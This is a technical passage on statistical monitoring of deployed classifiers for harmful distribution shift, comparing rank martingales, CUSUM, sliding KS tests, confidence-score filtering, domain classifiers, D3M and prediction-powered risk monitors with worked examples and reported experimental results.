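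When the reference set is small, the estimated curve is slightly off, so Z′ does not average exactly ½ even within-specs. A gambler who learns this bias can make money even though nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues build on a method by Shaer and colleagues that taxes each bet in proportion to its size and to the possible error of the curve. With 1,000 reference images and 99% confidence in the curve, the tax cancels any profit from a shift of less than 0.051 in the average rank.

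The rank martingales avoid the tax by computing the exact odds. Four reference scores divide the range into five intervals, and the first new score falls into each with probability 1/5. If it lands in the lowest interval, that interval is probably wide, so the next score has a probability of 2/6 of landing there and 1/6 for each of the others. In general, with n reference scores, the probability that the t-th new score falls into interval j is

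(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j counts the earlier new scores in that interval. The gambler bets against these probabilities instead of assuming equal ones.

The difference is large when there are few reference images. On severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, with 50 reference images, the rank martingale for Z′ − ½ needed 20 images to detect 80% of the changes, and the taxed method needed 94. With 30 reference images, they needed 23 and 3,757. The damage was present from the first image, which makes detection easier than it would be after months of normal operation. Without assumptions about the score distribution, the number of reference images also limits how well any test can perform, because new images, however many arrive, add no information about what the scores looked like before the change.

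Older *conformal* martingales rank each score among all the scores so far. After a change, the new scores join the comparison group and soon look normal. If the change is there from the first image, the test has no normal scores to compare with. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports that only a small fraction of such martingales detected a change that lowered accuracy by more than 10%, even when some normal data came first. It proposes monitoring the error rate directly where labels are available. KS(conf) avoids the martingales' weakness because its reference curve stays fixed.

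### A fault after months of normal operation

A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes gradually loses wealth, which delays the alarm when a fault occurs. Suppose Z′ alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 before the fault. With a constant stake of −1, each pair of images multiplies the wealth by 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. After 1,000 images the wealth is about 10⁻¹⁴, and the alarm then sounds 219 images after the fault instead of 27.

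The method of Liu and colleagues divides the starting wealth among many gamblers, each of whom begins betting at a different image. One of them begins just after the fault, with its share intact. The shares add up to 1, so the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds. They tested the method on the entropy of a vision transformer's outputs, using 1,000 reference images and a stream of 8,000 clean ImageNet images followed by severely damaged ones. The median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also prove that any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must become slower to detect a fault the longer it has run, with the delay growing in proportion to the logarithm of the time.

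Their method's memory use grows with the square of the number of images, which is manageable for 8,000 images but not for the 2.6 million frames that a video camera produces in a day. For video, it would have to skip frames or restart regularly, and each restart adds another α to the bound on the probability of a false alarm.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, removes the debt more cheaply. It adds up the logarithms of the same factors but never lets the total fall below zero:

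W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(1 + η(Z′_t − ½))).

The test raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. W can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm, and the test stores only one number besides the reference curve. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but for independent within-specs images the average time until it does is at least e^b images. With b = 13.8, that average is at least a million images, and in the example the alarm comes at most 83 images after the fault, however late the fault occurs. A million images take almost two years at one a minute, but nine hours at 30 a second.

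### A sliding KS test on text classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a sliding KS monitor on four text classifiers that judge whether a prompt is harmful. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. The window held 100 or 200 scores, and the first full window was the reference.

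The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as valid detections, meaning the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a control stream without a change. On average, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the change with a window of 100 and 45.6 prompts after it with a window of 200, so the window did not have to fill with new scores first. The changes were drastic, though, since the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference was harmless.

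Leong set the thresholds by a form of block calibration, running 50 streams without a change through the whole monitor for each classifier and taking the 97th percentile of their highest KS values. The false alarm rate should have been about 3% per stream, but it ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. This spread is not surprising, because with only 50 streams the threshold depends on the two or three highest values. The control stream was also one of the calibration streams, so the rates on fresh data could be worse.

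One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. If a camera moves from one shop to another, the test may well need similar recalibration.

The size of the reference set mattered more than the choice of test. When the share of prompts from the new source rose gradually to 30%, KS detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. Leong also compared KS with a betting test on sudden changes, using the same 500 reference scores for both. KS took 27.5 prompts on average to detect the change, and the betting test took 35.7.

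CUSUM did much better than KS on weak, lasting changes. In a simulation where 12% of the prompts were new, KS with a window of 100 caught 55% of the changes, after 1,421 prompts, while CUSUM caught all of them after 88. CUSUM did better because it accumulates evidence over time, whereas KS uses only what is in its current window. But the simulated scores came from a simple bell curve, and CUSUM started exactly when the change did. On the mixed traffic, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream and another on only 6.6% of them, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

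### CUSUM on blocks of driving data

A CUSUM can also add up the results of batch tests. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) uses a CUSUM to monitor a network that predicts where nearby vehicles will drive. It tracks the prediction error, which becomes known once the vehicles have moved. An image classifier gets no such feedback, so a CUSUM monitoring one would have to track something other than prediction error.

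Driving errors depend on one another. They switch between a low level in easy traffic and a high level in dense traffic, and each level can last several steps. Guo and Su therefore compare pairs of successive errors with a reference distribution of such pairs, which makes ordinary switching part of what counts as normal. They divide the stream into blocks of 50, compute the maximum mean discrepancy D_k between each block and the reference, and update

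W_k = max(0, W_{k−1} + D_k − ζ).

The offset ζ cancels the discrepancy that normal blocks show by chance. Guo and Su set it to 0.05, the average discrepancy for normal blocks, and write that W then tends to fall in normal operation. But W has no such tendency when the offset equals the average, so a slightly higher offset would be safer.

On three collections of driving data, with artificial shifts of about half a metre in the vehicles' paths, the method had AUCs of 0.93, 0.89 and 0.84. The best competing method, a CUSUM that models the two error levels, had AUCs of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77. In another comparison, the method's average delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for that CUSUM and 41.4 for a classical CUSUM.

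These delays are hard to interpret. A test that decides only at the end of each block of 50 cannot have a worst-case delay of 17.5 steps, so the experiments may have used a sliding window, which Guo and Su mention in a note on running time. They also give the average time to a false alarm as about 2, without a unit. This may be a logarithm, since a false alarm every two steps would make the monitor useless.

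The same rule works with KS(conf). For independent within-specs batches of 100 images, the KS statistic averages about 0.09, so one might choose an offset of 0.11 and an alarm level of 0.15. If four batches after a fault have KS statistics of 0.15, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.15, none exceeds the usual 1% threshold of 0.161. But W rises from 0 to 0.04, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16, so the fourth batch triggers the alarm. For video, the operator would have to choose the offset and alarm level by running the rule on long within-specs recordings with the frames in their original order.

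## What an alarm says about accuracy, and which images caused it

When KS(conf) raises an alarm, the confidence scores have probably changed. The operator still doesn't know whether the network is making more mistakes than before, or which of the thousand images in the batch are worth looking at.

### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

Accuracy can fall or hold steady whether or not a test raises an alarm. All four combinations have occurred in experiments:

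| | Accuracy fell | Accuracy held |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Rotated, shifted and zoomed digits | Familiar objects seen from the other side |
| No alarm | New photographs collected to match CIFAR-10 | Four years of new hospital patients |

Both examples of alarms come from Rabanser and colleagues. In the first, they altered between 10% and 100% of the MNIST test images. Most of their tests detected the change, and the network's accuracy fell further as they altered more images.

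The second example uses COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used images from angles of 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and images from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. Their tests detected a clear difference, which disappeared when they shuffled all the angles together. But the network recognised the objects just as well from the new angles. The images had changed, so the alarm was correct, but taking the network out of service would not have helped.

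Harmless alarms are also common outside image classification. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines networks that classify rows of tables, and counts a drop in accuracy as harmful if it is at least 4.84 percentage points. On four datasets, including bank marketing and hospital readmissions, accuracy dropped by less than this. All five ordinary change detectors in the comparison, including one based on plain confidence, still detected the change with an AUC of at least 0.9.

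*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of lower accuracy that usually raised no alarm. It uses CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that its creators collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, but that many networks label slightly less accurately. With α = 10%, the KS test on each softmax output raised an alarm for 7% of batches of 10 images, 5% of batches of 20 and 12% of batches of 50, which is about as often as it would for unchanged images. Larger batches might have revealed the difference. Another test, which applies the KS statistic to the entropy of several networks' combined outputs, raised an alarm for 68% of batches of 50. This test is closer to KS(conf), which Nguyen and colleagues did not try.

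The hospital patients come from the same study. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to records from each later half-year up to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and their own monitor, D3M, raised few alarms.

An adversary can also cause harm without raising an alarm. Sun and Lampert concede that someone who can alter every image while preserving the confidence scores can defeat any confidence-based test.

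### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the question

When the shop in the earlier example reclassifies tomatoes as fruit, labels that were correct become wrong, but the images and the network's outputs stay the same. Any test that uses only the images and outputs must therefore give the same result before and after the change.

Without labels, a test result is evidence about accuracy only if we assume something about how the data may change. Rabanser and colleagues note that, without such assumptions, a change in distribution can reduce accuracy by any amount, although many changes in practice are harmless.

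If the correct label for each image stays the same, the images that the network mislabels form a fixed set. The error rate is the probability of that set, so it cannot change by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of old and new images. In the supermarket where expensive products disappear, this distance is 0.1, so accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points.

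The operator can measure only the TV between the scores, which may be much smaller than the TV between the images, so a small change in the scores does not guarantee a small change in accuracy. A large change in the scores can also leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on the share of images that the network mislabels. For example, the scores may rise sharply if easy images replace difficult ones that the network also labeled correctly.

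Label shift is a stronger assumption, and it allows an actual estimate. In the earlier example, the network recognised 90% of wine bottles and 80% of vegetables. If wine makes up a share q of the images, accuracy is

0.9q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 + 0.1q.

When the share of wine images falls from 50% to 20%, accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. The operator can calculate this drop without labelling any new images, but the result is useless if a blurred lens caused the alarm.

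A third assumption is that confidence scores remain accurate as probabilities, so a score of 0.9 still means the label is right nine times out of ten. Average confidence would then equal accuracy. This assumption can fail badly, as it does when NASNetAlarge makes confident errors on random noise.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing the observed change in old labelled data and measuring performance there. They point out that the same change can come from the population or from a fault in the data pipeline, and that these causes work differently. In experiments with simulated faults, separating them generally improved the performance estimates.

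Similarly, if a camera's lens seems to have slipped, an operator could blur labelled reference images until their scores match those in the suspicious batch, then count the network's errors on them. A match does not prove that blur is the cause, because wrong exposure might shift the scores in the same way.

### Picking images from the fullest bin

Looking at some of the images is often the quickest way to find the cause of an alarm, but if only a few images in a batch of 1,000 are foreign, a random selection may not include any. The 2018 preprint by Sun and Lampert therefore adds an optional filtering step to KS(conf). The 2019 version lists only two routines, calibration and batch testing.

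The filter uses the normalised scores Z′, which spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the classifier is within-specs. For a batch of m images from which the operator wants to see w, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m/w bins of equal width, rounding the number of bins up.
2. Count the scores in each bin and choose the fullest.
3. If this bin holds more than w images, discard some at random until w remain.

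With m = 1,000 and w = 10, there are 100 bins, each expected to hold 10 images. Ordinary images contribute about equally to every bin, so a large surplus in any one bin probably comes from something new.

Suppose the batch contains 900 ordinary images and 100 bobcats. All the bobcats score in the top fifth of the reference range, and 20 of them fall in the highest bin, along with about 9 ordinary images. Ten images picked at random from that bin would include about seven bobcats on average, compared with one if they were picked from the whole batch. The ten least confident images would include none, because every bobcat has a high score.

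Sun and Lampert tested the filter on their mixed batches of ordinary images and unfamiliar animals. Whenever KS(conf) raised an alarm, they selected ten images and counted how many were foreign. The filter consistently did better than random selection. Selecting the ten images with the lowest confidence worked very well for bats but did worse than random selection for blue whales and bobcats. Changing the number of selected images made little difference.

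The filter helps less when the foreign images' scores are widely spread. If 200 of the 1,000 images are foreign and their scores are spread evenly over the lower half of the range, each bin there holds about 8 ordinary images and 4 foreign ones. The operator then sees three or four foreign images among the ten, compared with two in a random selection.

Sun and Lampert suggest using the count in the fullest bin to estimate how many of the selected images are foreign, but this estimate needs a correction for chance. Even in a batch of 1,000 ordinary images, the fullest of the 100 bins typically holds 18 or 19. Treating everything above the expected 10 as foreign would wrongly count nearly half the images in that bin. An operator can measure the normal count by recording how many images the fullest bin holds in many within-specs batches.

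If the camera freezes, all the copies land in one bin, so the operator sees ten identical pictures and immediately knows the cause. But if a product has stopped appearing, the filter has no foreign images to show. The empty bins may then be more informative, since the operator can look up which reference images used to fill them.

### Labelling the most distinctive images

Rabanser and colleagues select images using the domain classifier from their comparison of tests. They train the classifier on half of the old images and half of the new ones, then test it on the rest. If it does significantly better than guessing, they rank the new images by how confidently it identifies them as new and show the operator the highest-ranked ones.

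Unlike the filter, this method uses the images themselves, so it can find new images whose confidence scores are ordinary. Many of the top-ranked images from MNIST were sixes, which revealed the cause of the unplanned difference between its training and test images. A separate KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues also tried to find the images whose removal would most increase a test's p-value, but the results were unremarkable.

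The operator can use the same ranking to check whether the change is harmful. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the operator compares these labels with the classifier's predictions. Many errors suggest that the change is harmful. With this check, Rabanser and colleagues correctly identified the altered digits as harmful and found the difference between the original MNIST sets harmless. They report that the check needs labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 in a batch of 10,000.

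The most distinctive images are not a fair sample of the batch, so the network's accuracy on them does not estimate its overall accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 90% of ordinary images, but a tenth of the new batch shows a product that it always gets wrong. Its overall accuracy is then 81%. If the domain classifier ranks the new product first, the network will be wrong on all ten of the top images. The operator will then know that the network cannot handle this product, but not whether the product makes up 1% or 50% of the batch.

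A random sample measures overall accuracy without this bias, but it takes more labels. With 100 random labels, the estimate in this example has a standard error of about 4 points, so the drop from 90% to 81% is barely noticeable. Labeling a few of the distinctive images reveals a specific problem, and labeling a larger random sample shows how much that problem affects overall accuracy.

Unlike a confidence test, the domain classifier needs stored reference images, enough new images to train on, and the computing power to train a second network. The harm check also needs someone to supply correct labels. KS(conf) could run continuously on the device, with the domain classifier trained on a server only after an alarm.

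### D3M and disagreement among plausible models

Some monitors aim to raise an alarm only if accuracy has fallen. One of these, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), is based on the idea that several models may fit the old data equally well. If they also agree on the new images, the old data probably determines the right labels for those images too, but if they disagree, at least some of the models must be wrong.

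Nguyen and colleagues avoid training many separate networks by replacing the last layer with a Bayesian one. For each image, this layer outputs a bell curve for each raw score instead of a single number. The average over these curves gives the deployed prediction, and random draws from them represent alternative models. The monitor works in two stages.

During calibration, the test takes a batch of m within-specs images and makes 5,000 sets of draws. In each set, it draws raw scores for every image, converts them to probabilities with a softmax, and samples a label from those probabilities. It then computes the share of images whose sampled label differs from the deployed prediction, and keeps the highest share among the 5,000 sets. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high this maximum normally gets.

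In operation, the monitor computes the maximum disagreement for m new images and raises an alarm if it exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the calibration values. For example, if 90% of the calibration batches had a maximum disagreement of at most 30%, a new batch with 40% would trigger an alarm at α = 10%.

The table gives detection rates at α = 10% for CIFAR-10.1 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the new images come from a different hospital. Both changes reduce accuracy. Detectron is an older disagreement method that retrains networks during operation.

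| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS per output | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| KS on combined entropy | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Detectron | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With 200 images, D3M detected at least 99% of the batches on both datasets. These figures are optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for high detection rates on the changed data. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false positive rate below 10%, and reported only those. A user would have no changed data for choosing the settings, but could easily check the false positive rate on held-out images.

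In another hospital experiment, the researchers trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the new data. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including the ordinary ones, detected the change. D3M's advantage was therefore in raising fewer alarms when performance held steady, as it did over the four years of new patients.

The theory behind D3M gives less assurance than it seems to. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct label for each image stays the same, and try to prove that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a loss of accuracy. The rise must be at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the TV between the old and new images and ε is a small permitted error. But the probability of any fixed set of images can rise by at most κ, and this includes the set on which two fixed models disagree, so no real change in the images can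 meet the condition.

D3M is also closer to a confidence test than its description suggests. At the standard softmax temperature of 1, used for CIFAR-10.1 and the hospital records, the probability that a drawn label differs from the deployed prediction is one minus the confidence score. The expected disagreement rate in a batch is therefore one minus its average confidence. Taking the highest of 5,000 disagreement rates raises this figure, but also does so for calibration batches. So D3M should behave much like a one-sided test of mean confidence, and would probably miss harmful changes that raise confidence.

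Unlike KS(conf), D3M needs a special last layer, labelled data to train it, and access to the network's internal features. The rest of the network can stay unchanged. In the Camelyon17 experiment, for example, Nguyen and colleagues trained only the last layer on top of a pretrained ResNet. Once deployed, the monitor needs neither labels nor the training data.

### A few true labels among many synthetic ones

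Other label-free methods try to predict the errors directly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes one by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that purely label-free methods need hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration. Their method avoids such assumptions by using a small, steady supply of true labels.

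At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled images and a larger number of unlabelled ones. A second network provides synthetic labels for all of them. The monitor then estimates the deployed network's error rate as

R = ηU + L − ηS.

U is the share of unlabelled images on which the deployed network disagrees with the synthetic labels, and S is the same share for the labelled images. L is the deployed network's true error rate on the labelled images. The factor η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

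Suppose that, over many steps, U is 20%, S is 18% and L is 25%. With η = 1, the estimate is 20% + 25% − 18% = 27%. Both groups of images come from the same source, so U and S are equal on average. Poor synthetic labels therefore don't bias the estimate, though a good second network makes it less variable. The monitor sets η from past data, giving synthetic labels less weight if they have proved uninformative.

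The monitor averages these estimates over all steps so far and computes a lower bound on the true average error rate. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance that the operator chooses. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, whatever form the change takes. A harmless change like the one in COIL-100 should therefore rarely cause an alarm, however many images arrive.

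Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones per step. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a variant that measured squared error and used the deployed network itself to supply the synthetic labels, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

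In the main experiment, the synthetic labels shortened the delay by about a fifth, from 200 steps to 160, so most of the evidence still came from the true labels. The permitted probability of a false alarm was also high, at 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

Averaging over the whole history delays detection after a long quiet period. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 50%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Even with exact error rates, the average does not pass 15% until about 1,430 steps after the jump. After only 1,000 quiet steps, it takes about 143. Restarting the monitor regularly would limit this delay but add false alarms, just as it does with martingales.

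The monitor's main requirement beyond those of a confidence test is a continuing supply of correct labels. At one label for every 16 images, a camera that takes one picture a minute needs 90 labels a day. Someone must also choose the images at random, since labelling only the easy or suspicious ones would bias the estimate. However, the monitor can detect errors that leave the images and scores unchanged. If the shop reclassifies its tomatoes, the true labels will eventually reveal the mistakes, but KS(conf) will not detect them.
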